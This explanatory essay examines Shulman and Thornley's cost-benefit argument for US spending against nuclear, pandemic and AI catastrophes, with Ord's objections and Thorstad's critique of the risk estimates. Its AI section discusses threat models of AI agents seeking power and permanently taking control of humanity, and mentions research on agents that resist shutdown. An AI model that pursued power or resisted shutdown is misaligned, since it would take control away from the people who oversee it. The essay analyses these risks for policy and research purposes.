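# Does cost-benefit analysis alone justify large spending against catastrophe? Shulman and Thornley's case and Thorstad's reply

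## Why look for a case that does not depend on future generations

In cost-benefit analysis, a government estimates a policy's costs and benefits in money and approves the policy if the benefits are larger. US agencies routinely apply it to rules on matters such as road safety and pollution. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that the same method already justifies far more US spending against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even when they count only the interests of people alive today.

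The best-known arguments for large spending against catastrophe come from longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go well is a moral priority. Shulman and Thornley have both worked at institutions associated with it. Shulman was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and an adviser to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, according to the 2021 profile *Carl Shulman*. Thornley, a philosopher, wrote the paper at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. He is now at MIT, where he works on training AI agents that never resist shutdown, according to the Future of Life Institute's page *Elliott Thornley*.

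Thornley posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, on 19 March 2023. The Global Priorities Institute, which closed in July 2025, issued it as a working paper, Shulman and Thornley (2024). The final text is chapter 16 of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) and published by Oxford University Press. The chapters apparently came out in August 2025, since Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden's *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* is dated 18 August. David Thorstad is an assistant professor of philosophy at Vanderbilt University, according to Syndicate's *David Thorstad*. He disputes the paper's starting point because he thinks the risk estimates in this literature are exaggerated.

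### The longtermist argument and its two faults

The longtermist argument concerns existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction or permanent collapse. Its premises are that the expected number of future people is enormous, that their lives will be good in expectation, and that, other things equal, a future containing more good lives is better. If these premises are true, most of what makes extinction bad is the loss of everyone who would have lived later, rather than the billions of deaths.

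Suppose, for illustration, that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. A policy that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million then saves a million future lives in expectation. If the future population would be larger, the same policy saves more lives, so an even smaller reduction in risk would justify the same sacrifice.

Shulman and Thornley find two faults in the argument from future generations as a basis for government policy. First, many people reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. They can think extinction would be terrible for the people it kills and still deny that anyone loses out by never being born. Second, the argument "overshoots" by supporting far more spending on prevention than most citizens would want. A government that took the premise seriously could pay researchers large salaries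 to abandon technologies that carry even a very small existential risk. It could also build self-sustaining underground colonies, cut off from the rest of the world, whose residents train to rebuild civilization. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut Social Security, medical care and parks.

Toby Ord, the philosopher whose book *The Precipice* (2020) supplies most of the paper's risk estimates, disagreed with the second charge when the paper appeared on the forum. A person can believe that everyone matters equally, whenever they live, and still limit what a government may force some people to sacrifice for others. Ord's own budget advice was modest. He suggested raising world spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, from under a thousandth of a percent of world output, with 1% as a possible longer-term target.

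Thornley replied that the paper was aimed at the best-known longtermist argument, the one about enormous numbers of future people, and he agreed that other longtermist arguments do not overshoot. He worried instead that those arguments give a government no standard for how much an intervention must reduce risk, per billion dollars of cost, to be worth funding. This seems the better reason for wanting cost-benefit analysis. Ord is right that a longtermist can stop short of extreme demands, but it is hard to set a budget from that alone.

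Shulman and Thornley cite Richard Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) as their precedent for using cost-benefit analysis on catastrophes, and Seth Baum argued in 2015 that the case for confronting catastrophes need not appeal to far-future benefits. Jason Matheny's 2007 paper on human extinction is closer to what Shulman and Thornley want to avoid. They say Matheny calculated cost-effectiveness on longtermist assumptions and then compared the result with the thresholds governments use for ordinary life-saving. They argue that if governments funded everything that passed such a mixed test, most citizens would find the level of spending unacceptable.

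### How US agencies value a small risk of death

To compare lives saved with dollars spent, an agency needs to put a dollar value on reducing the risk of death. It bases that value on what people pay for small reductions in their own risk, or accept for small increases. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) starts from the observation that safety matters in many private decisions, including which job to take or product to buy.

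If two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,180 more a year, then ten thousand workers who take the riskier job will together receive an extra $11.8 million a year, and on average one of them will die each year from the added risk. The workers are accepting $11.8 million for one expected death. This amount is the value of a statistical life, which is the money value of saving one expected life through small reductions in many people's risk. Someone who pays $118 for a smoke alarm that cuts their risk of death by 1 in 100,000 reveals the same value. Real studies are much harder than this example suggests, because they have to separate the danger of a job from everything else that affects its pay.

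The wage premium here is invented, but the total matches the Department of Transportation's official figure for 2021, which the chapter uses. The department keeps its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) up to date, and it now gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen. These figures don't measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death or what a particular person is worth.

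Economists can also value years of life instead of whole lives. W. Kip Viscusi's latest estimates from US labor markets include a range of $600,000 to $800,000 per year of life, based on fatality rates by industry and occupation and a 3% interest rate, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026).

Agencies reduce later costs and benefits by a yearly percentage, called the discount rate, before comparing them with present ones. Shulman and Thornley give the two usual reasons. One is opportunity cost, since money the government does not spend today could earn a return elsewhere. The other is that people prefer to have good things sooner. OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, gives an example in *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*. At a 7% rate, $200 million counts as $187 million if it falls one year later, $175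 million after two years and $163 million after three.

The choice of discount rate matters a great deal over longer periods. At 3%, a benefit ten years away keeps about 74% of its value, and a benefit a century away keeps about 5%. At 7%, those figures fall to about 51% and 0.1%. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis therefore gives the distant future very little weight, which is a large part of why it does not justify excessive spending against catastrophe.

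The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the government's guidance on analyzing regulations, prescribed discount rates of 3% and 7%. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the Biden administration's 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate and lowered the 3% rate to 2%, with still lower rates for effects after 2079. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, dates the revision's rescission to January 2025, and EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* quotes the executive order that brings back the 2003 text. The budget director also restored the 1992 version of the separate guidance on federal spending programs, in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought 2025). The 7% that Shulman and Thornley adopt as their most cautious rate for regulations is therefore official again.

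### What longtermists should ask for

In the political half of the chapter, Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to press governments to fund every measure against global catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test. They use "global catastrophe" to mean an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They think this is achievable because cost-benefit analysis is already in place. Executive orders since the Reagan administration have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules that ignored the results.

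Recent events make that look a little less secure. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the harm to health from fine particles and ozone, as OPB's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reported. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026), the agency said it stopped because its earlier valuations were too uncertain. An official who finds deaths from air pollution too uncertain to value in dollars is unlikely to be more comfortable with estimates of the probability of an engineered pandemic.

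Some projects longtermists want would fail a cost-benefit test even if the test worked well. The chief example is refuges, large bunkers in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild afterwards. Refuges would save few people alive today, so a calculation that counts only present lives gives them almost no value. Shulman and Thornley therefore add altruistic willingness to pay, which is what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, including benefits to future generations. They take the idea from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argued in 2017 that agencies should count such commitments. They also point to precedents. When the Justice Department assessed a rule on access for disabled people, it noted that the rule would be worth its cost even if people who do not use wheelchairs would pay only pennies each for it.

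A standard objection to counting altruism at all is that people who care about their neighbors also care about their neighbors' tax bills. An analyst who counts only their pleasure in seeing others benefit will therefore overstate what everyone wants to spend. Shulman and Thornley accept the objection in general but argue that it does not apply to refuges, because future generations will not have to pay for them.

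If 330 million Americans each gave $5 a year, they would raise $1.65 billion annually, which Shulman and Thornley consider enough for extensive refuges. Nobody has measured whether Americans would give that much. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when respondents were prompted to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose a future much better than today. This is some evidence that arguments can change opinion, though respondents could agree that extinction is uniquely bad without paying anything.

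Shulman and Thornley claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy, one that treats the absence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. They argue that returns diminish steeply, for two reasons. First, they think the most effective measures, such as AI safety research and early detection of pathogens, already pass the cost-benefit test, so a longtermist government would have only weaker ones left to add. Second, each measure reduces the benefit of the others. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance of then causing an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance would, on its own, remove half a percentage point, as would a monitoring system that halves the second. But whichever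 is added later removes only a quarter of a point, because the other has already halved the risk.

The second reason is weaker than the example suggests. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that their proposed measures would cut the risk of global catastrophe this decade by 0.5 percentage points, from about 1.85%. Nearly three quarters of the risk would remain, so a further measure that removed a fixed share of it would do nearly three quarters as much good as it would have done at the start. A full cost-benefit policy would fund more than those measures, so the remaining risk might be smaller. Still, the argument depends mostly on the first reason, that no very effective projects are left after a cost-benefit policy has funded the ones that pass its test. That is a judgment about particular projects. Shulman and Thornley illustrate it with a graph, but they say the exact position of each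 project on it is provisional, and they don't estimate the gap between the two policies.

Shulman and Thornley also want longtermists to commit to this policy rather than treat it as a first step toward more spending. In their view, longtermists may try to persuade citizens to care more about the future, but should not lobby, even in private, for more spending than citizens would be willing to pay for. One reason is respect for other people's preferences. The other is strategic, because if the public suspects longtermists of planning to go further, it may exclude them altogether, which would be worse for both present and future people.

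### The dispute over "democratically unacceptable"

The chapter calls a strong longtermist policy "democratically unacceptable", by which it means that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. Ord was among the readers who found this confusing. The definition is about feasibility, but the phrase suggests that there is something undemocratic about governing for the sake of future people. Ord firmly rejected that suggestion, arguing that voters elect representatives to act on their ideals as well as their interests, and that the leaders people most admire have often moved ahead of public opinion, as in the ending of slavery. He would have preferred "democratically infeasible".

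Thornley answered that there was nothing wrong with advocating for future generations, which the paper itself recommends. He and Shulman objected to governments adopting policies that go significantly beyond what the present generation would pay for. They considered such policies infeasible, but chose the word "unacceptable" because they also thought there would be something morally wrong with them.

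Ord agreed about extreme cases, such as a policy that halves incomes to lower existential risk by one in a million, but doubted that the point held in general. His example was a safety program that costs $10 million and is expected to save a tenth of a life. At $100 million per life, it fails a cost-benefit test by a wide margin, yet governments regularly enact such rules and nobody calls them undemocratic. Thornley conceded the example and said that a policy is unacceptable in his sense only if its cost exceeds what citizens are willing to pay by both a large factor and a large absolute amount.

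That concession narrows the claim considerably. The claim still rules out the underground colonies and deep cuts to Social Security, but Ord was proposing neither. It does not show that a government would wrong its citizens by spending a few billion dollars more on refuges than they would have chosen to give.

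## Shulman and Thornley's calculation, step by step

No event has ever killed 5 billion people, so nobody can calculate the risk of a global catastrophe directly from the historical record. Shulman and Thornley instead set the baseline risk mainly from published estimates, above all Ord's. The baseline risk is the probability of global catastrophe over a stated period if governments take no new measures.

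### The baseline risk

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics. The AI figure is the product of a 50% chance that someone builds human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if that happens. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1%, since humanity would probably recover eventually. Shulman and Thornley therefore use his 5% estimate for any full-scale nuclear war.

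If the three risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them this century is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. To convert this to a risk per decade, Shulman and Thornley assume that every decade carries the same risk, x. Then 1 − (1 − x)^10 = 17%, so x is about 1.85%.

A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion out of fewer than 9 billion people. If everyone is equally likely to die, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe this decade is at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or 1.03%. About 6.45% of Americans will die of other causes during the decade, which brings the average risk down to roughly 1%. Shulman and Thornley describe this as about 10 times the risk of dying in a car accident, although the 41,000 road deaths a year they cite imply a ratio closer to 8.

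The 17% combines estimates of different things. An existential catastrophe need not kill 5 billion people. AI systems could destroy humanity's potential by permanently taking control, yet leave most people alive, so the 10% may be too high as an estimate of global catastrophe. The 3% is probably too low, because a pandemic could kill 5 billion people and humanity could still recover. Shulman and Thornley don't adjust the 3% for this.

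The 5% figure is right only if a full-scale nuclear war would always kill at least 5 billion people. One of Shulman and Thornley's sources is Luisa Rodriguez's 2019 estimate that famine after a war between the US and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people in expectation, but that is an average, and many such wars could kill far fewer. Shulman expects a milder nuclear winter than Rodriguez does and more success in feeding survivors, though he still expects billions of deaths. He and Thornley also put the chance of nuclear war this century at around 3%.

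Shulman and Thornley concede that this decade may be safer than later ones, if the most dangerous AI and biotechnology are more than ten years away. They think better preparation in later decades at least partly offsets the greater danger.

### What the package would cost

Most of the money would go to biosecurity, including better protective equipment, safer laboratories, and prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics. It would also fund a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a proposed network that would monitor wastewater and waterways for genetic traces of new pathogens. The nuclear measures include taking US missiles off hair-trigger alert and keeping AI out of nuclear command systems. The government would also fund AI safety research and work on AI governance.

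| Measure | Cost over ten years |
| --- | --- |
| Pandemic preparedness, at the rate of President Biden's 2023 budget request ($88.2 billion over five years) | $176.4 billion |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory for the US ($18.4 billion to set up, $10.4 billion a year to run) | $122.4 billion |
| Larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention ($80 million a year) | $0.8 billion |
| Nuclear measures | up to $10 billion |
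| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion. Biosecurity accounts for about 94% of the itemized cost and AI for about 3%, even though AI is the largest of Ord's three risks. They guessed upper limits for the cost of the nuclear and AI measures and took the other figures from published budgets and proposals.

### What the package would be worth

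The benefit in dollars is:

risk reduction × 5/9 × 330 million × value of a statistical life ÷ (1 + discount rate)^10

The first three terms give the number of American lives the package would save in expectation. Multiplying by the value of a statistical life turns that number into money. The last term discounts the benefit by ten years, because Shulman and Thornley assume the government pays the whole cost at the start of the decade and gets the whole benefit at the end.

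In their cautious case, the package lowers the risk of global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 1.85% to 1.75%. Each American's risk of death then falls by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. Dividing that by the package's costs gives a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.6, and a policy passes if its ratio is above 1.

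Their preferred case combines their best guess of 0.5 points with the department's main value for 2021 and a 3% discount rate.

| | Cautious case | Preferred case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in risk this decade | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 1.6 | 20 |

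The ratio rises by a factor of about 12 between the two cases. The larger risk reduction contributes the most, a factor of 5, and is the only input with no official value. The higher value of a life contributes a factor of about 1.7 and the lower discount rate about 1.5.

Some of these benefits go to people who are not yet born. Shulman and Thornley use population projections and life expectancies to calculate that about 80% of the American years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people who were alive in 2025. The rest would go mainly to children born between 2025 and 2035. 80% of $646 billion is about $517 billion, which is still more than the $400 billion cost. This lets them say the case does not depend on future generations.

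The margin of benefit over cost is narrower if an analyst values years of life at the thresholds common in health care. American health researchers often cite $50,000 for a quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of life weighted by health. Shulman and Thornley argue that inflation and income growth since the mid-1990s would take that figure above $100,000. At $100,000, the cautious case gives a benefit of $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At $50,000, the benefit is half that and the package fails a cost-benefit test, though they believe many of the separate measures would still pass.

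The result also depends on how many deaths define a global catastrophe. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why the paper set the threshold at 5 billion when other writers use lower ones. Thornley answered that he and Shulman thought this threshold was enough by itself to bring the ratio above 1, and that he was less sure about thresholds of 1 billion deaths or 10% of the population. The formula counts only the minimum number of deaths for each prevented catastrophe, so with a threshold of 1 billion, the 5/9 would become 1/9, and the package would have to prevent five times as many catastrophes to produce the same benefit.

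### Where the 0.1 points comes from

The formula does not include the baseline risk, so replacing 1.85% with 1% or 5% would give the same $646 billion, as long as the package still lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Ord's estimates therefore support the result only indirectly, by making a reduction of that size believable.

Shulman and Thornley say they lack the space to defend the 0.1-percentage-point figure fully, so they ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours, which differ in whatever we are uncertain about. If our evidence gives a 55% chance that a Democrat wins the next presidential election, a Democrat wins in 55% of these worlds. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one world in every 1,000, and they call this a low bar.

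Saving one world in 1,000 is just what a reduction of 0.1 percentage points means, so the thought experiment restates the claim without adding evidence for it. The claim is easier to judge against the baseline risk. At 1.85%, between 18 and 19 of every 1,000 worlds are heading for a global catastrophe this decade, and the package has to save one of them, or five for the preferred estimate of 0.5 points. Saving one in 18 sounds modest for $400 billion. But if the baseline risk were much lower, the package would have to save a much larger share of the worlds heading for catastrophe, and a reader would need a better reason to believe that it could.

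### What the current official figures change

Replacing $11.8 million with the Department of Transportation's current $14.2 million raises the ratio in the preferred case from 20 to about 24. The department's page doesn't update the low figure of $7 million. If that figure has grown in proportion, it is now about $8.4 million, and the cautious ratio is about 1.9. Part of the increase in these ratios is due to inflation, which will also have raised the cost of the package.

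Using the 2% discount rate from the Biden administration's revision of Circular A-4, rather than the restored 7% rate, would raise the cautious estimate of the benefit to about $1.04 trillion and the benefit-cost ratio to 2.6. That revision applied to newly proposed rules for less than a year from March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Most of the package is spending rather than regulation, and the White House budget office publishes separate discount rates each year under its circular on federal programs. But an analyst could not use those rates here, because OMB (2026) excludes cost-benefit analysis of public investment from them.

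The discount rate matters this much only because of the assumption about timing. Much of the cost, such as running the observatory, would in fact be spent year by year. If the reduction in risk came on the same schedule, discounting would shrink costs and benefits by the same proportion, and the cautious ratio would be 3.2 at any discount rate. Some delay is likely, since a vaccine program protects nobody in its first year, so the ratio under the other cautious assumptions probably lies between 1.6 and 3.2.

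### Ord's objection about averages

The version Thornley first posted on the forum contained only the cautious case, and Ord doubted that this case was enough to secure the funding. A government can buy the measures separately, or buy less of each, and under cost-benefit analysis each additional part must be worth its own cost. If the whole package only just passes and its parts differ much in effectiveness, the weaker parts will fail. Ord guessed that the US would fund something notably more modest.

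Thornley agreed that this was important and that a more detailed analysis would have to address it. But he argued that nearly every assumption in the cautious case counts against the package. He and Shulman rounded the cost up by $80 billion, used the lowest official value of a life and the highest discount rate, and ignored every catastrophe that kills fewer than 5 billion people. He thought each measure could plausibly pass on its own under more reasonable assumptions. He then added the paragraph containing the preferred case to the paper.

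The cost list allows a rough check of that claim. On the cautious assumptions, each hundredth of a percentage point of risk reduction is worth about $65 billion. If Ord's 10% estimate for the century is right, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself by removing about 1/700 of the decade's AI risk. To break even, the $10 billion for nuclear measures would have to remove about 1/330 of the nuclear risk, and the $300 billion for biosecurity about 15% of the risk from engineered pandemics. Ord's objection is therefore strongest against the biosecurity measures, which account for nearly all of the cost. Shulman and Thornley have a separate argument for those measures, based on pandemics the size of COVID-19.

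### Britain and other countries

The calculation also depends on the country. Britain has about a fifth of the US population, so a British government that counts only its own citizens would count about a fifth of the benefit. Ord added that Britain values a statistical life at about £2 million, roughly a fifth of the US figure, and estimated that the package would fail a British cost-benefit test by a factor of about 25.

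The benefit shrinks by a factor of 25 only when the comparison is with the main US value of a life. In the preferred case, this cuts the ratio of benefits to costs from 20 to 0.8, so the package narrowly fails. In the cautious case, which already uses a low value of a life, the package's costs in Britain would be about 9 times its benefits. Britain would not buy exactly this package, since much of the money would go to monitoring American wastewater. Still, Ord is clearly right that most countries are too small or too poor for the argument to work for them alone.

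Thornley replied that such countries could join a coalition and share the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 points. On the cautious assumptions, it is too expensive for the US alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill. Ord answered that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when every party would gain. He also thought that if the case relies on such agreements, Shulman and Thornley have less reason to say that nobody needs to go beyond cost-benefit analysis.

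Thornley accepted this, but found some encouragement in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In Sunstein's account, the treaty succeeded because cost-benefit analysis favored US action even if no other country joined, and favored it more strongly if others did. This is a good precedent for the US, where the package passes a cost-benefit test without help from other countries, but a weaker one for a country where it passes only if others pay.

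### Whether passing the test is enough

A measure can pass a cost-benefit test and still be a poor use of money compared with the alternatives. A writer on the forum raised this objection to an earlier version of Shulman's argument. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible should compare a project with the best opportunities anywhere in the world, which is a much harder standard to meet than what the US government will pay to save an American.

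The package looks less impressive when compared with global health programs. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at up to $80,000 each. Lowering it by 0.5 points would save lives at up to $16,000 each. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated at the time that global health programs such as distributing bed nets could save a life for about $4,500. Those programs could not absorb $400 billion at that price, but a donor with a smaller sum would do better to fund them first.

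The same writer roughly estimated the cost of the best work on each risk, leaving future people out, and got much lower figures: $375 per life for AI, $1,000 for biosecurity and $1,250 for nuclear war. These figures depend heavily on their assumptions. The AI figure assumes that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would remove a hundredth of Ord's 10% risk. The biosecurity figure started at about $104,000 per life, and the writer then assumed that the best work is about 100 times as effective. A commenter added that returns probably fall steeply after the first billion dollars. The writer concluded that, without counting future people, work on existential risk is roughly as cost-effective as work on global health and animal welfare, and that giving it strong priority may require caring about future generations.

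This limits how much Shulman and Thornley's argument helps longtermists who might hope to drop future generations from their case and keep the same priorities. It does not refute Shulman and Thornley, who are advising a government with a duty to its own citizens. They claim that the package would save American lives more cheaply than many transport and environmental regulations do. In the cautious case, it costs about $2.2 million per American life before discounting, far below the official value.

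### Speculative inputs

Ord still worried that the result depends on educated guesses about how much the package would lower the risk. Analysts usually disapprove of basing large funding decisions on such guesses, so he did not expect officials to make the package a high priority even if it passed.

Another commenter thought the probabilities might not survive public comment, White House review and litigation if an agency used them to justify a regulation. He recommended break-even analysis, in which the analyst calculates how much the risk would have to fall for the benefits to cover the costs, and officials then judge whether a reduction that large is plausible. The method suits the calculation well because every term in the formula except the risk reduction has an official value or a fairly firm estimate.

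Thornley agreed that speculative estimates were a major problem and wanted researchers to make them less speculative. He also pointed out that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Thorstad objects that the estimates of catastrophic risk are biased upward.

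## Thorstad's reply: the risks are overestimated

Thorstad disagrees with this literature mostly about evidence rather than ethics. In a *Blog update* (2023) on the Effective Altruism Forum, he listed consequentialism and expected value maximization among the views he accepts or finds sympathetic. But he doubts that humanity currently faces high levels of existential risk.

Thorstad has published his case against the risk estimates mainly in *Exaggerating the risks*, a series on his blog Reflective Altruism that had reached its twentieth part by January 2026. In the posts on biology and AI, he examines estimates by Ord and others, not Shulman and Thornley's formula, and he discusses existential catastrophe rather than the deaths of 5 billion people. Only some of his points apply to the chapter.

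### Objections the calculation avoids

Thorstad is better known for arguing that longtermists overstate the value of preventing extinction, even if the risk is as high as they think. He says they often confuse cumulative risk with risk over a shorter period. Humanity lasts a billion years only if it survives all ten million centuries, so a policy that affects this century alone can barely change its chance of lasting that long. He also says they take a huge future population for granted.

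Third, he complains that they ignore background risk, the risk that remains in later centuries. If every century carried a 20% risk of extinction, humanity could expect to survive only four more centuries after this one. At 0.1% per century, it could expect 999. High background risk makes getting through this century less valuable, because humanity would probably not last long afterwards.

Longtermists can avoid this result with the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall for good. Thorstad thinks they underestimate how strong this assumption is. The largest estimates of value require the risk per century to fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, then stay that low for perhaps a million or a billion years.

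Shulman and Thornley's argument doesn't depend on any of this, because they count only lives saved this decade. Background risk matters to their argument only because a person saved now could die in a later catastrophe. Even at their figure of 1.85% a decade, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe over the following four decades is about 93%.

Thorstad's series on the harms of reducing existential risk, which he began in 2024, is more relevant to the calculation. It covers surveillance, delayed technology, inequality and distraction from other problems. The chapter's $400 billion is all government spending and includes nothing for these harms. If the AI governance work in the package delayed useful technology by even a year, the loss could be large compared with the $10 billion budgeted for AI.

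### Engineered pandemics

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) examines Ord's arguments for the 3% estimate, which Ord states as 1 in 30. He accepts most of Ord's facts about biology, but objects that skeptics accept them too and that Ord never shows how they lead to 1 in 30.

Ord's discussion of laboratories is an example. He describes experiments in which the Dutch researcher Ron Fouchier passed H5N1 bird flu through ferrets until it could spread between mammals. He notes that the cost of sequencing a genome has fallen by a factor of 10,000 since 2007, and he lists escapes from secure laboratories. He concludes that even the highest security level is inadequate for pathogens that could cause a pandemic as bad as the 1918 flu, or worse. Thorstad answers that nobody expects a repeat of 1918 to end civilization. He adds that the US government commissioned a thousand-page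 report on the risks and benefits of such experiments, and the largest death toll modeled in the report was 80 million. This counts against Shulman and Thornley too, since 80 million is less than a sixtieth of the 5 billion deaths in their definition.

On biological weapons, Ord stresses the size of the Soviet program, which employed 9,000 scientists and reportedly stockpiled more than 20 tons of smallpox and of plague. Thorstad finds this selective, and quotes an expert who concluded that in 20 years the program never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. I think the expert's conclusion is weaker evidence than Thorstad suggests.

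Armies want weapons that spare their own side, and a highly contagious pathogen wouldn't do that, however many people it could kill. The Soviet record is therefore better evidence that states won't want such a pathogen than that they couldn't make one. Ord suggests that a state might want one as a deterrent. Thorstad replies that nuclear weapons already serve that purpose and are much easier to aim. He also points out that Ord gives the idea only a sentence.

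Ord also worries about small groups, because as biotechnology gets cheaper, more people will be able to misuse it, and one of them may want to kill everyone. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 22 people with nerve agents and tried and failed to weaponize anthrax. Thorstad denies that the cult sought to destroy humanity, and says that even if it had, this would show motive rather than means. He cites Catherine Jefferson and colleagues on the question of means. They expect any bioterrorist to use an imperfect strain and crude delivery, and to kill far fewer people than the mass-casualty scenarios suggest. But they are describing the most likely attack, and the expected number of deaths may depend more on the worst one.

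Some of Thorstad's evidence is about extinction rather than global catastrophe, so it supports him less here. He notes that disease is the confirmed cause of only one mammal extinction, that of a rat on Christmas Island. But that count leaves out any species that lost more than half its members and then recovered, and Shulman and Thornley would call a loss on that scale a global catastrophe. The great plagues are better evidence for him. They killed 25% to 50% of people in the regions they struck, and even the upper figure, applied to the whole world, would mean about 4 billion deaths, which is short of a global catastrophe as Shulman and Thornley define it.

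Thorstad says that most experts are deeply skeptical of Ord's claim. Readers on the forum objected that the post he relied on cited two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four experts. One reader added that experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament put the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 1%, although many of them came from the effective altruism community. Thorstad has shown that some serious researchers reject estimates like Ord's, but not that most do.

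Another reader objected that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and that nobody could have data on it yet. This is a fair defense of Ord, whose estimate covers the whole century. It helps Shulman and Thornley less, because the more of Ord's 3% comes from biology in the 2080s, the less of it falls within the decade their package covers.

### AI

When Thorstad discusses AI in the early posts, he mainly criticizes a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith divided the risk into six steps, from advanced AI agents becoming feasible to an existential catastrophe. He estimated the probability of each step given the earlier ones, then multiplied these to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070.

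One of Thorstad's three posts on the report is about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all find some of the same things useful, above all power. The argument for catastrophe also requires that AI agents would pursue power because it is useful, and that their pursuit would permanently disempower humanity. Neither claim follows from instrumental convergence alone. Money is useful for almost any human goal, yet few people rob banks. But bank robbers face police who are about as capable as they are, and a very advanced AI system might not face anything comparable.

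Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that a wide variety of AI agents would seek power. In a separate paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. If he is right, the case for power-seeking has to rest on informal arguments and on evidence of how AI systems behave. There is far more of that evidence now than when he wrote about Carlsmith in 2023.

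Doubts about a single step can greatly change Carlsmith's answer. He gave a 40% probability to the step that says it is much harder to build AI agents that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. A reader who gives this step 4% instead, and accepts everything else, gets a total of about 0.5%.

Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* concerns the idea that self-improving AI agents will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate, until they far surpass humans. He gives five reasons for doubt:

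- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures.
- The slowest part of a process can hold back the rest.
- Computer hardware will run into physical limits.
- Large increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in performance.

He then argues that the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, who defend the hypothesis, do not give enough support for the growth it assumes.

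These are reasons to expect slower progress, and AI developments since he wrote the paper are an obvious way to test them. But Ord's estimate does not depend on runaway self-improvement, since many roughly human-level systems might be dangerous enough. A reader could accept everything in the paper and still lower Ord's 20% chance of catastrophe from human-level AI only somewhat.

### Whether the estimates are biased

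Thornley's defense of speculative estimates works only if they are unbiased. Thorstad gives several reasons to think that they are too high.

Thorstad's first argument concerns the probability we should start from. He complains that effective altruists stress how large the future population could be without equally stressing how small probabilities can be. Most events have a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, perhaps one in ten billion or much less, so anyone who claims 1 in 30 needs a solid argument. This is persuasive for a specific event, such as a particular terrorist attack, but less so for a broad category, such as an engineered pathogen killing most of humanity this century. That category covers every laboratory, state and group that might release one, and many small chances can add up.

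He also plans to write about past overestimates, including early fears of self-replicating nanobots, and about the philosopher Petra Kosonen's argument that current predictions of catastrophe will probably fail because past ones did. But a 3% forecast isn't proved wrong when the event doesn't happen. Climate change offers a better test, because scientists can study each mechanism separately. According to his *Blog update*, Thorstad examined crop failure, heat stress, sea level rise, tipping points and runaway warming, and found no credible scientific basis for large estimates of near-term existential risk. If he is right, people who make high estimates were too pessimistic in the area where others can best check their work.

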